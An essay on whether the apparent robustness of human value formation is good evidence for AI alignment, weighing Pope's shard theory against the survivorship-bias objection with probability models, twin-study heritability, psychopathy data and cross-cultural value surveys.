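# Does the robustness of human values only reflect what evolution discarded?

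## What is claimed when human values are called robust?

To call human values robust is to say that people come to care about recognisably similar things even though their genes, upbringings and brains differ. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) infer that forming values is not a delicate process, since a delicate one would go wrong more often. They find this encouraging for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, because a process that tolerates such variation in humans may also tolerate it in machines. Critics answer that evolution had already discarded the brains that produced maladaptive values, so the survivors would look robust even if working brains were rare. The disagreement arises partly because "robust" can mean two different things here.

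### From genes to values

Two processes shape what a person values. Natural selection changes the genome across generations, and within each life, the brain that the genome has built learns from experience. Selection affects a person's values only indirectly, by acting on genes, which influence values mainly through the learning process (the rules by which experience changes the brain) and the reward circuitry (the inborn part of the brain that signals which outcomes to reinforce). Value formation is the process by which a learner with these comes to care about some things and not others.

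Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who argues for robustness, said in a June 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast that the genome wires in a few behaviours, such as the heartbeat, the flinch from pain and the tendency of the eyes to follow faces. On his account, it sets the rough layout of the rest of the brain but stores little behaviour there. The brain then learns by predicting what its senses will register next, and by reinforcement, in which a reward makes whatever the brain was doing just beforehand more likely to recur. The inborn rewards are crude, such as the reward for sugar, but things that regularly precede a reward become rewarding too. For example, a dog that always hears a certain sound before its treat comes to like the sound. Similarly, genes specify a circuit that rewards sugar but not the wish for ice cream, which a child learns by growing up around it.

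The reinforcement part has some independent support. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* reports that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel reward-prediction errors, the differences between the reward a learner expected and the reward it got. This makes it plausible that brains do something like reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show which rewards matter for anything as elaborate as a moral outlook.

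Pope does not think people are blank slates. As evidence, he told Filan about an experiment in which rats learned to avoid a device that sprayed very salty water into their mouths. When the experimenters injected the rats with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight back to the sprayer, though salt had never been rewarding to them. Pope's explanation is that the genome supplies a simple predictor of salt in the mouth. During life, this predictor comes to respond to whatever the rat has learned to associate with salt, and a hardwired rule makes that thing attractive when the body runs short of salt. So genes can influence learned motives without specifying them in detail. Pope's starting guess for any behavioural trait is that genes and environment contribute about half each.

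He also draws a consequence that statisticians would call screening off. Let *c* stand for one person's learning process and reward circuitry, *e* for that person's environment, and *V* for the values that result. Then

Pr(*V* | *c*, *e*, evolutionary history) = Pr(*V* | *c*, *e*).

Evolution affects a person's values only through *c* and *e*, so someone who knew both fully would learn nothing more about *V* by studying evolution.

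Training an AI system has a similar inner process. Engineers choose an architecture, which is the pattern of connections in an artificial neural network, and give its parameters (the adjustable strengths of those connections) random starting values. They choose an objective that scores the network's performance and a learning algorithm that improves the score. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, writes a typical step of such an algorithm as

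θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + ηₙ *P* ∇*L*(θₙ).

Here θₙ is the full set of parameters after *n* steps, *L* is the objective, ∇*L*(θₙ) is the direction in which the objective rises fastest, ηₙ is the size of the step, and *P* is a matrix that adjusts the direction. A training run repeats this step many times. For a chatbot, engineers also pick the text from which the network learns to predict the next word, and then a reward function that reinforces some answers over others. The resulting model has dispositions, such as to help, to refuse, or to flatter.

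One training run, Grimmer's inner loop, corresponds to a lifetime. Evolution corresponds to an outer loop that repeatedly restarts training, changing the starting parameters and the learning algorithm between runs. Grimmer gives this comparison a mathematical basis by proving that a lineage under mutation and selection behaves like a noisy climb up the logarithm of fitness. However, engineers usually choose a network's learning algorithm and architecture by hand, and those choices can build in something like innate knowledge. For example, a convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, starts with the built-in assumptions that neighbouring points belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

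### Two properties under one word

A *configuration* is one complete choice of learning rule, architecture, reward function and settings. Every newborn and every AI training setup has one. A configuration does not include the experience or data that the learner then receives.

*Local robustness* is how far one can change a working configuration before the values it produces change. The *viable fraction* is the share of all possible configurations that would produce values of the kind in question, which in this dispute are usually recognisably human ones. Nobody has an agreed way of counting all possible configurations, so the viable fraction is much easier to reason about than to measure.

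A padlock illustrates the difference between the two. Suppose its combination has three numbers, each from a dial of 40 marks, and the mechanism is loose enough that each number can be off by one mark either way. If the combination is 12-30-7, then 13-30-6 and 11-29-8 also open the lock, so someone who knows the combination can make small errors and still get in. But only 27 of the 64,000 possible combinations work, so a thief who guesses at random has about a one in 2,400 chance on each try.

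Healthy people have quite similar brains and reward circuitry, so ordinary variation among them is mainly evidence about local robustness. Using it to estimate the viable fraction requires further argument.

### Pope's claim and the first objection

The claim grew out of a dispute over what evolution implies about AI. Pessimists, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, often argue that training a system hard on some objective gives no assurance that the system will care about that objective. They point to natural selection, which favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of a creature's genes in its own descendants and those of its relatives. The humans it produced do not pursue fitness, and many use contraception.

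In July 2022, in an online discussion of research plans for alignment, Pope replied that this was the wrong comparison. He argued that evolution shaped the human learning process and reward circuitry, which then shaped values, and that an AI's training run is much more like the learning than the evolution. Human learning also provides far more to observe, because billions of people have each formed values with slightly different brains and surroundings, whereas the human species evolved once. He gave rough weights to the sources of evidence on how training objectives relate to the values a learner ends up with: about 66% for human learning, 4% for evolution, and 30% for everything else, including economics, game theory and current results in machine learning. He said he had not considered the numbers very deeply. In a fuller version of the argument he cut the 66% to 60%, and he later added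 that his weights had shifted a good deal further, towards results from machine learning.

Pope claimed that there is a predictable relation between the rewards in a person's life and the values that person ends up with. Someone who grew up loving dogs, for example, probably does not want a future without dogs, and would not get rid of them after becoming very powerful. Pope did not argue that people pursue whatever their reward circuitry rewards. Most people would refuse to press a button that drove that circuitry to its maximum but killed a member of their family.

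He also conceded that the differences between people sample only a small and restricted part of the space of possible learning processes, but argued that evolution samples even less of it. That is a fair point against anyone who relies on the evolutionary comparison, but the human sample is still narrow.

Another participant immediately raised this problem. In humans, they argued, "reward circuitry/brain architecture mostly doesn't change", while "we would need to find these somehow for AI", and the search would look much more like evolution than like learning. On this view, the prediction about dog lovers works only because human reward circuitry already contains something that favours compassion across a wide range of environments, and it would fail with a different reward function. Billions of people are billions of draws from one small neighbourhood of configurations, so they allow a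 very precise estimate of what happens in that neighbourhood but provide little evidence about the rest of the space.

In reply, Pope made the robustness claim explicitly. He pointed out that people blind from birth acquire ordinary human values, although evolution can hardly have prepared for their case, and concluded that value formation "can't be that sensitive to delicate parameters" of learning or reward. He also argued that engineers need not search blindly for a reward function, since they can train one on human judgements, train a model on those judgements directly, or start from a language model and adjust it. A slightly stronger reward for playing with dogs, he said, produces a person who likes dogs slightly more, not one who wants to fill the universe with microscopic dog faces. He noted that reward circuitry cannot install compassion directly and can only reward actions that compassion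 probably caused. Pope thought this a very dumb method, and reasoned that since it works in people, the problem can't be that hard.

The reply about dogs is persuasive, but it supports only local robustness, because it concerns a slight change to a reward function that already works. The reply about compassion shows that at least one crude set of rewards is good enough, but the objector was asking how many other crude sets would have worked as well. Pope's best evidence is blind people, because blindness is a large change and selection had little opportunity to correct for it.

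### Shard theory and the wider claim

Pope's confidence rests on shard theory, a view of values that he developed with Alex Turner, another alignment researcher. It treats values as context-dependent influences on decisions, or "shards", which reinforcement builds up during life. Pope told Filan that reward is the chisel that shapes these influences, not the thing a person values. Filan brought up people who keep Oreos out of reach because they know they would want to eat them, and Pope thought shards explained the habit well. An agent that put one fixed value on biscuits and another on fitness would weigh the two and gain nothing by hiding the packet. Hiding it makes sense if the wish to be fit is active during calm reflection and the appetite is triggered by the sight of a biscuit, because the wish to be fit can then lead the person to prevent that trigger.

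If that is how values form, we should expect some local robustness. A person's concerns would come from many rewarded encounters with people, food, animals and so on, and a modest change in one reward would strengthen or weaken one influence while leaving the others roughly unchanged. The same reasoning gives less support for robustness to large changes. If every reward that involves other people were removed, it is hard to see, on shard theory's own account, what would build up a concern for them.

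By June 2023 Pope was making a broader claim. Filan suggested that if humans and neural networks learn from different kinds of data, one should expect them to turn out quite different. Pope again cited the blind, and added people who have lived with a single brain hemisphere since shortly after birth. He took the blind as evidence that it is "weirdly easy to learn morality even from quite varying types of data", and thought human values were probably "pretty robust" to the learning process as well. A year earlier he had been talking about the parameters of learning and reward, but now his claim also covered the data. Evidence that values are robust to one kind of change need not show that they are robust to the other.

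### What would follow for AI

If the claim held in its strong form, with a large viable fraction, engineers would not need to reconstruct the brain's reward circuitry in detail. A competent learner, sensible data and a rough signal of approval would usually be enough, and mistakes in the settings would mostly change how much a model cared about something, seldom what it cared about. Pope leans toward this view. He told Filan that shard theory had made him a lot more optimistic because it suggests that a simple process can produce very complicated values, and that process seems to him similar to how neural networks learn. For the same reason, he rejected the complaint that OpenAI's use of human feedback to shape its language models is "fake" alignment research.

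If human values are only locally robust, that is less reassuring. Engineers could safely make small mistakes with a working configuration, but they would still have to find one first.

Pope has an argument that would make the size of the viable fraction matter less. Yudkowsky holds that the space of possible minds is vast and that humans occupy a tiny part of it, so AI designs could land almost anywhere. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that AI systems will probably occupy only a small part too, because engineers train them by processes rather like human learning and largely on text that humans wrote. If so, AI designs won't be picked at random, and the odds for a random configuration hardly matter. But the part that AI systems occupy may not be the same as the human one, and training on human-written text does not give them human reward circuitry.

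His practical advice also fits a little awkwardly with the strong claim. He recommended to Filan that AI systems form values by the same underlying process as humans, as far as possible, and compared this to copying a painting by hand. A photograph records the colours more exactly, but a painter will also reproduce the texture of the brushwork, which the photographer may not have thought to capture. This caution makes sense if the process may matter in ways nobody has identified. But the more confident one is that values come out much the same whatever the process, the less reason there is to copy the human one.

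The objector's problem of finding the right reward function has become a research programme. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, a 2026 revision of a guide to the risks of AI that learns as brains do, makes "reward function design" a priority for alignment, alongside efforts to reverse-engineer human social instincts. Reward function design would be a strange priority if almost any reasonable reward function led to humane values.

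## How could natural selection make a fragile process look robust?

Pope's critics appeal to survivorship bias in their reply. When a process removes failures before anyone looks, the remaining successes are a poor guide to how often failure occurs.

The usual illustration comes from the Second World War, when the mathematician Abraham Wald worked for a group of statisticians at Columbia University who advised the American military. In the popular story, officers wanted to add armour where returning bombers had the most holes, and Wald told them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there had not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found little evidence for the dramatic details. Wald's eight memoranda are highly technical and give the military no advice, and only one deals with the different parts of a plane. But Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis later confirmed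 the core of the story. The military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Wald assumed, on good evidence, that enemy fire struck all parts evenly, and inferred that the parts with few hits on returning planes were the vulnerable ones.

Wald also found a way to estimate what the missing planes would have shown. In one example, 400 planes fly a mission and 380 return. Of those that return, 320 have no hits and the other 60 have 102 hits between them. If enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes, and every hit is equally dangerous, then each hit has about a 15% chance of downing a plane. Someone who examined only the returning planes might conclude that hits are harmless. Wald could work out the risk because he knew how many planes had set out, but nobody has the corresponding number for brains.

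### The argument in steps

Several people made the same point about values in online discussions of Pope's work. One wrote that AI systems will not, by default, face anything like the pressures that shaped humans, and asked, "How fragile is the process for humans?" The same person asked which parts of it engineers could safely simplify or skip, and how anyone would find out. A defender of shard theory replied that the process is probably not that fragile, and imagined a person who grew up with the rewards for scuttling spiders and for small fluffy animals swapped. The defender thought you and that person would get along mostly fine. This is a prediction of the theory that no one has yet confirmed by observation.

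Another comment explained that selection acts on a reward signal through the behaviour the signal actually produces. Suppose a variant of the reward for social approval made most children who had it indifferent to their own families. Those children would have left fewer descendants, and the variant would have become rarer, however sensible its design looked. This weakens Pope's remark that rewarding kind actions is a very dumb method that nevertheless works. The method may be crude, but selection has had a long time to settle on rewards that work in human brains.

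Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Natural selection removed configurations that produced maladaptive values, because the people who had them left fewer descendants.
2. The values it kept include ones that people hope to see in AI systems, such as concern for others.
3. Everyone alive has a configuration close to ones that passed this filter, so people would form such values fairly reliably whether the viable fraction was large or small.
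4. The configurations that engineers choose for AI systems have not passed this filter.

Therefore, the reliability of human value formation is little evidence that a configuration chosen by engineers would produce such values.

A *filter* here is any process that removes some configurations before we observe the rest. A *selection effect* is a pattern in what we observe that comes from the filter rather than from all the possibilities. Premise 4 also depends on what AI developers discard, which is a separate matter.

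The conclusion is only about evidence. It doesn't imply that the viable fraction is small, or that only evolution can produce humane values. Some people do go that far, such as one commenter who called every alignment strategy that relies on empathy or social rewards "hopelessly naive" because AI will not undergo the same evolutionary pressures. A reply pointed out that the same reasoning would prove that planes can't fly, since nobody subjected them to evolutionary pressure for flight. That is a good answer to the strong claim, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim about evidence. Nearly every healthy sparrow can fly, from which engineers could infer that flight was possible, but not what share of winged machines would get off the ground.

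### Two hypotheses and two searches

Premise 3 is the least obvious, so it is worth putting numbers to it. Let *f* be the viable fraction, and take two hypotheses. On *Common*, half of all configurations work, so *f* = 0.5. On *Rare*, one in a million works, so *f* = 0.000001. Suppose that evolution draws *N* configurations independently and keeps any that work. The chance that it finds at least one is

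Pr(success) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ.

If *N* is a billion, the search should turn up about a thousand working configurations on Rare. The chance that it finds none is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a decimal point followed by more than 400 zeros. Failure is even less likely on Common. But an engineer who tries only ten random configurations on Rare will almost certainly find none that work.

| Search | Chance of success on Common | Chance of success on Rare | Likelihood ratio |
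|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution, a billion draws | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 1 |
| Engineer, ten draws | 0.999 | 0.00001 | about 100,000 |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a success is if Common is true than if Rare is true. For evolution, it is almost exactly 1, so someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before learning that humans exist should still think so afterwards. That person should give the engineer about a 50% chance of success, the average of near-certainty if Common is true and near-zero if Rare is true. If the engineer then succeeded, that would almost settle the question in favour of Common.

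The billions of people alive count as a single success here, because one search produced them all.

Evolution's success does count as evidence against some hypotheses. If *f* were one in a trillion, a search of a billion draws would succeed only about one time in a thousand, so finding a species with working values would favour Common over that hypothesis by a thousand to one. In general, the observation is evidence against viable fractions well below 1/*N*, but it barely helps distinguish among fractions well above it.

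This filter differs from what philosophers call observer selection, though the two are easily confused. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine the argument that human-level AI must be feasible because blind evolution produced human intelligence. They point out that every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors, whether intelligence arises on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The failures go unseen because nobody exists on the failed planets to notice them. Natural selection, by contrast, works through differences in reproduction, and would have removed maladaptive values even if someone had been watching. The two filters also affect different traits. Observers do not need echolocation, so finding it on Earth is fair evidence that it evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that if it occurs on either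 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and both are equally likely beforehand, the discovery makes 100% a hundred times as likely as 1%. Yet natural selection has certainly filtered echolocation in bats, so we can infer little from the fact that most bats can echolocate about how many possible bat brains could. Unlike the argument about values, correcting for observer selection also requires a choice between disputed principles for reasoning from one's own existence, one of which makes it almost certain that intelligence evolves fairly easily.

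### Correcting the toy model

Evolution keeps what works and modifies it, rather than drawing each configuration independently. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) recounts how Richard Dawkins illustrated the difference with a monkey that has to type the 28-character phrase "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". On a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar, a random attempt has roughly one chance in 10⁴⁰ of being right. If each correct character stays in place once the monkey hits it, the phrase takes about 28 × 27 = 756 keystrokes on average.

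This correction strengthens the selection argument. A cumulative search can find configurations far rarer than one in a billion, so the existence of humans rules out less than the formula suggests. Such a search works only if partial success brings some benefit, as it plausibly did for some values. A parent that looked after its young half the time would have raised more of them than one that never did. Engineers can also search cumulatively, so ten blind draws is an unfair picture of how they work, but they need a way to measure partial success. If a model that cares a little about people gets the same score as one that has only learned to sound caring, engineers can't use the score to get from one to the other.

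A different correction supports Pope. Natural selection can act only on variants that mutation produces, so evolution tends to find designs that arise often. Martin and colleagues tested this with biomorphs, branching figures that Dawkins's computer program draws from nine numerical genes. In their simulations, a moderately fit figure that mutation produced often could take over a population instead of a fitter one that mutation produced rarely. They also note that RNA molecules 126 units long could fold into about 10¹² different shapes, even when the shapes are described coarsely, but the 68 shapes in a database of natural functional RNA are all among the 96 that random sequences produce most often.

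If brains are anything like RNA, the way evolution found to form values is more likely to be common than the weasel example suggests. The bias also favours outputs with short recipes, and shard theory's recipe is fairly short because it is mostly crude rewards and general-purpose learning. But a shape can be among the most common of a trillion and still make up a small share of the total. Martin and colleagues also note that a random sequence would be unlikely to perform a given biological function, even though the functional molecules have common shapes. Similarly, evolution might easily arrive at the general layout of a human brain but not at the rewards that make a person humane.

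The toy model also leaves out ordinary variation among people, which is evidence about local robustness. The padlock had some local robustness even though its viable fraction was small. How high can local robustness be when the viable fraction is tiny?

Biologists have studied the same question for genes. They define the robustness of a trait as the average chance that a single mutation leaves it unchanged, and its frequency as the share of all possible genetic sequences that produce it. If nature assigned traits to sequences at random, the two would be equal, as *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness* explains. A one-in-a-million trait would then hardly ever survive a mutation. In reality, similar sequences tend to produce the same trait, which makes robustness much higher. Mohanty, Greenbury and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype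 maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve*, proved that it can be no higher than

1 + logₖ(*f*) / *ℓ*,

where *f* is the frequency, *ℓ* is the length of the sequence and *k* is the number of options at each position. Measured robustness follows roughly the same formula in a wide range of biological systems. The pattern is not universal: *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* reports robustness above frequency in most of the systems it covers, but not all.

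To apply this to value formation, imagine a configuration as a row of 100 switches, of which 20 must be in the right position and the rest don't matter. Only one configuration in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, works. But a working configuration still works 80% of the time after one random switch is flipped, as the formula gives. If only one switch matters, half of all configurations work, and a random flip is harmless 99% of the time. The viable fraction is about half a million times larger in the second case, but local robustness only rises from 80% to 99%.

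Even with billions of people to observe, it is hard to tell 80% from 99%, because selection has also screened the variation among them. People who inherited a wrong setting of one of the 20 switches would have tended to leave fewer descendants, so most of the remaining inherited differences would be in switches that don't matter. Human variation would then look almost entirely harmless under either hypothesis, much as the hits on the returning bombers did. Selection may also have made development more tolerant of change, but the argument does not depend on that.

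### What would still shift the odds

Changes that selection never screened are much more informative. Suppose an accident flips ten of the 100 switches at random. If 20 switches matter, the chance that the accident misses all of them is about 9.5%. If only one matters, the chance is 90%. So finding that a person has ordinary values after such an accident raises the odds of Common more than ninefold. An accident that flipped a different random ten, with the same outcome, would bring the total increase to almost ninetyfold. A million people who suffered the same accident would add very little, because the same ten switches would have changed in all of them.

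Pope's examples of people blind from birth or with a single brain hemisphere are closer to such accidents than ordinary variation is. How much they shift the odds depends on whether they change switches that could plausibly matter. Blindness changes much of the brain, but perhaps little of what makes a person care about others. A change in the circuitry that rewards social contact would be a better test.

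One might also look for similar values in separate branches of the animal kingdom. Shulman and Bostrom use this kind of evidence to study intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently. If animals with very different reward circuitry had independently come to care for one another in recognisably similar ways, that would count against hypotheses on which evolution usually fails to find such configurations. But it would not separate Common from Rare, because a billion draws succeed under both hypotheses, however often evolution repeats the search. Shulman and Bostrom add that even distant relatives may have inherited the same lucky trait without our noticing. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive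 proteins that their common ancestor already had. Similarly, caring mammals may all depend on circuitry that an early mammal was lucky to have.

Engineers' attempts avoid this problem, at least where developers' selection has not hidden the failures. To interpret the successes, we would need to know the total number of attempts, just as Wald knew how many planes had set out.

### Did selection favour kindness?

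Premise 2 needs more scrutiny than it usually gets. Selection favoured reproduction, so it favoured kindness only where kindness led to more surviving descendants. People's intuitions about this are unreliable. Pope gave Filan the example of an experiment that penalises groups of beetles for breeding too fast. Most people first guess, wrongly, that the beetles will nobly restrain themselves.

Kin selection is the best-understood case. A gene for helping relatives can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so a helper who gives up one child must enable a sister to have more than two extra children. For a first cousin, it must be more than eight. Kin selection readily explains devotion to one's own children, and it works even though parents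 have far more power than infants do.

Reciprocity can make helping unrelated people advantageous if the favour is likely enough to be returned. The condition is roughly *wb* > *c*, where *w* is the probability of return, *b* is the value of the returned favour and *c* is what the helper gives up. This is easy to meet among neighbours who expect to deal with each other for years, and hard to meet with a traveller passing through or someone too weak ever to return the favour. People also choose whom to hunt with, marry and trust, so a reputation for generosity can bring better partners, and even helping someone who can't reciprocate may be worthwhile if others see it. This partner choice also favours sincere kindness over calculated kindness if others tend to notice the calculation.

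None of these mechanisms favours secret kindness to strangers or much concern for animals, and all of them are compatible with cruelty to outsiders. So premise 2 is plausible for care within families and among allies, but doubtful for the wider compassion that people most want from a powerful AI system.

Even within that narrower range, selection may not have required kindness. According to *niceness is unnatural*, kindness persisted because kinder ancestors had more children than their less kind siblings, presumably because it helped them form alliances and gain trust. But a record of honesty, or a mind that others could easily read, might have earned trust just as well. A participant in the discussions of Pope's theory inferred that a rerun of evolution under similar pressures might produce creatures just as fit as we are, whose ideal world would seem almost worthless to us. The same person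 proposed simulating evolution twice and checking how far the inhabitants of one run approve of the other's world, but doubted that this could work yet.

If that is right, passing the evolutionary filter would not be enough to make an AI system kind. Engineers may be able to do better by selecting directly for what they want. *grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* includes the argument that training can instil aligned behaviour whereas evolution cannot, because training resembles artificial selection, which can favour helpfulness and self-sacrifice in a way that natural selection does not. The selection argument leaves out this advantage, though the advantage is smaller to the extent that engineers can select only for how a system behaves under observation.

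The wider compassion may instead be a by-product. One commenter, a vegan, reported seeing animals as equal in moral importance to human children, and suspected that parental instincts were the reason. Selection would then have favoured the care of infants, and learning would have extended that care further than reproduction required. In that case, selection for compassion itself could not explain why people reliably develop it, and the selection argument would lose its simplest explanation. If selection had neither favoured nor disfavoured compassion at all, humanity would be one unfiltered draw. The probability that such a draw is compassionate is 0.5 on Common and one in a million on Rare, so our compassion would be evidence for Common over Rare by 500,000 to one.

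That figure greatly overstates Pope's case. Evolution selected from configurations that already produced parental care, so at most the figure suggests that compassion often follows from parental care in brains like ours. It gives little reassurance about a system that starts without anything like parental care. We also chose to explain compassion after finding that we had it. Another participant compared the origin of human values to a gunshot. A gun that has fired one bullet can be expected to fire another, but not to hit the same spot. Any species that examined its own values would find that evolution had produced those particular values, however unlikely they were.

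Selected values should also vary less than by-products do. If concern for strangers is a by-product, it should vary more from person to person and from society to society than care for one's own children does, unless culture has made it more uniform.

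## How alike are human values in the first place?

We first need to know how much people's values differ before we can check whether concern for strangers varies more than care for one's own children. Pope and his critics mostly skip this step. Both sides tend to assume that value formation nearly always succeeds in people, and they argue about why.

### Twins and the heritability of values

*Human Values Across the Lifespan* defines values as broad goals that hold across situations and act as guiding principles in a person's life. Researchers usually measure them, like personality, with questionnaires. To estimate how far genes account for the differences in people's answers, they compare identical twins, who share virtually all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If the two kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings,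 any extra resemblance between identical twins comes from genes. Let *r*ᵢ be the correlation between identical twins on some trait, and *r*ₓ the correlation between fraternal twins. Then

*A* = 2(*r*ᵢ − *r*ₓ), *C* = 2*r*ₓ − *r*ᵢ, *E* = 1 − *r*ᵢ.

*A*, the heritability, is the share of variation that comes from genes. *C* is the share that comes from surroundings the twins have in common, such as their parents and neighbourhood. *E* is the share that comes from everything that makes identical twins differ, including measurement error, as *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* points out.

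For example, *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* reports a correlation in cooperativeness of 0.59 across 423 identical pairs and 0.40 across 408 fraternal pairs. So genes account for 38% of the variation, shared surroundings for 21% and everything else for 41%. These estimates are loose, with a plausible range of 19% to 57% for the genetic share.

In adults, the genetic share is often similar and the effect of a shared upbringing smaller. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* cites heritabilities of 45% for anxious attachment to other people and 39% for avoidant attachment, with no detectable effect of shared upbringing on either. It also describes altruism as substantially heritable, and increasingly so with age. According to *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, however, shared upbringing has a relatively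 large and lasting influence on several abnormal traits.

Studies that look only at parents and children can't separate the effects of genes and upbringing. In *Young Children Respond to Moral Dilemmas Like Their Mothers*, children agreed with their own mothers 71.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% for randomly paired mothers and children. The extra agreement could come from genes, conversation at home, or both.

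In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used findings like these to argue against shard theory. He cited a meta-analysis of more than 14 million twin pairs, in which the average heritability across thousands of traits was 49%, and a review that put the heritability of political values at about 40%. Moral intuitions, religiosity and vegetarianism are heritable too. Miller read shard theory as a near-blank-slate view, in which everyone inherits the same few crude rewards and develops values from them through experience. He argued that the influence of genes should then fade as experience accumulates, but in one study the heritability of children's helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven. He added that brain imaging studies have found heritable differences throughout the cortex, which shard theory describes as starting out more or less random.

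This would be a good objection if Pope's theory required everyone to have identical reward circuitry, but it doesn't, and he already expects genes to matter about as much as environment. One defender of shard theory described two ways that differences between brains would lead to different values. People might find different things rewarding, or they might be better or worse at something and so have different experiences. A child who finds praise unusually pleasant will seek more of it, and a child who reads easily will spend more time with books. Heritability could then rise with age simply because older children choose more of their own company and activities. The imaging results are harder for his theory to explain, though genes could influence the large-scale wiring of the cortex while the fine connections still began at random.

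### A share of the differences

Miller's figures can't show how different people are, because heritability is a ratio:

*h*² = variance due to genes / total variance.

Heritability doesn't measure how much people differ. The heritability of generosity could be 40% on an island where nearly everyone gives between 9% and 11% of their income to strangers, and also 40% on an island where some people give away everything they have and others rob passers-by.

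Heritability can also be close to zero for a trait that genes control almost completely. Nearly everyone is born with ten fingers, and most people who have fewer lost them in accidents. The genes for growing fingers barely vary, so they explain little of the variation in finger number. If selection had made the genetic basis of parental love equally uniform, twin studies would find low heritability for the remaining differences, even if parental love depended heavily on genes.

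Two unrelated people differ in roughly one letter of DNA in a thousand, so a heritability of 40% shows that small genetic differences affect what people value. It also implies that a person one standard deviation above average in the relevant genes will be, on average, about √0.4 ≈ 0.63 standard deviations above average in the trait. We would need to know the size of a standard deviation in some unit that matters to tell whether this is the difference between a generous person and a slightly more generous one, or between a kind person and a cruel one.

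Studies that measure DNA directly also give lower figures than twin studies. *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* cites a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 people that put the heritability of personality at around 40%, with higher estimates from twin studies than from family or adoption studies. Measured common DNA variants account for about 18%. Genetic scores predict even less of the variation between individuals. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* drew on up to 682,688 people, and the scores built from it explained between 1% and 3% of the variation in personality among 4,532 others. Values have been studied less in this way, but Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, found that a genetic score for neuroticism was associated with people's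 priorities across a whole range of values. The association rose and fell smoothly around the circle in which psychologists arrange values.

Thousands of genetic variants each seem to change personality slightly, and no common variant transforms it. This lends some support to what Pope said about small changes to the reward for playing with dogs. But the same pattern would appear in a much more fragile system, because selection keeps the most damaging variants rare, and a study of common variants would miss them.

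### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is the clearest case of ordinary human variation that looks like a failure of values. People with psychopathy tend to be callous and manipulative and to feel little guilt or empathy. In 2021 Sanz-García and colleagues pooled studies of the general adult population and estimated the prevalence at 4.5%, but at only 1.2% in studies that used the standard clinical checklist. Psychopathy is more common in men. It is a matter of degree, so these figures depend on where researchers draw the line.

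Extreme callousness in children is quite heritable. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues studied thousands of pairs of British twins whose teachers had rated them at age seven. Genes accounted for about two thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest, and shared upbringing for none of it. Many callous children do not become psychopathic adults, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a decent home and an approximately human brain are enough to make someone care about others.

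Under simple assumptions, a person can have little concern for others without having very unusual genes. Suppose callousness follows a bell curve, its heritability is one half, and the top 1% of people count as psychopathic. This group is on average about 2.67 standard deviations more callous than the population average, and genes would account for half of that, or 1.33 standard deviations. Genetic differences alone have a standard deviation of √0.5, or about 0.71, so the typical psychopath would be about 1.9 genetic standard deviations from the average. Roughly 3% of people are at least that far out, and most of them are not psychopaths, because psychopathy usually also takes some bad luck in experience or development.

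One explanation for why selection has not removed such genes is that mutation keeps producing new harmful variants, which selection takes time to eliminate. If a gene mutates once in 100,000 births and the faulty copy reduces its carriers' number of offspring by 1%, the faulty copy settles at a frequency of about 0.00001 / 0.01, or one in a thousand. With a thousand such genes, and two copies of each in every person, the average person would carry about two faulty copies, and a few people would carry many more.

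The other main explanation is frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait helps its carriers only while it is rare. Cheats do well among trusting people. As cheats multiply, everyone becomes warier and cheating works less well, until cheats and honest people have the same number of children on average. Selection would then keep a small share of people callous indefinitely. Nobody has settled which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

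If mutation causes psychopathy, psychopaths are failures that selection has not yet removed, and they offer a rare look at configurations just outside the range that works. If callousness instead helps people reproduce when it is rare, selection has also kept a minority who lack the values people want in AI systems. That would be a further problem for the premise that selection kept those values.

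Pope's side can answer that a failure rate of about one in a hundred is low, and that psychopaths still want recognisably human things such as money, status and excitement. Both points are fair and support local robustness in a loose sense. But psychopaths lack concern for others, which is what people most want an AI system to have.

### Agreement across cultures

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the best-known scheme for comparing values across countries. *Basic Values, Career Orientations, and Career Anchors* lists his ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, power, achievement, security, conformity, tradition, universalism and benevolence. Benevolence means concern for people one is close to, and universalism means concern for everyone and for nature.

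In 2001 Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared how people ranked these values, using representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, schoolteachers from 56 and college students from 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism consistently ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83% of the samples, the average ranking correlated at least 0.80 with the worldwide ranking.

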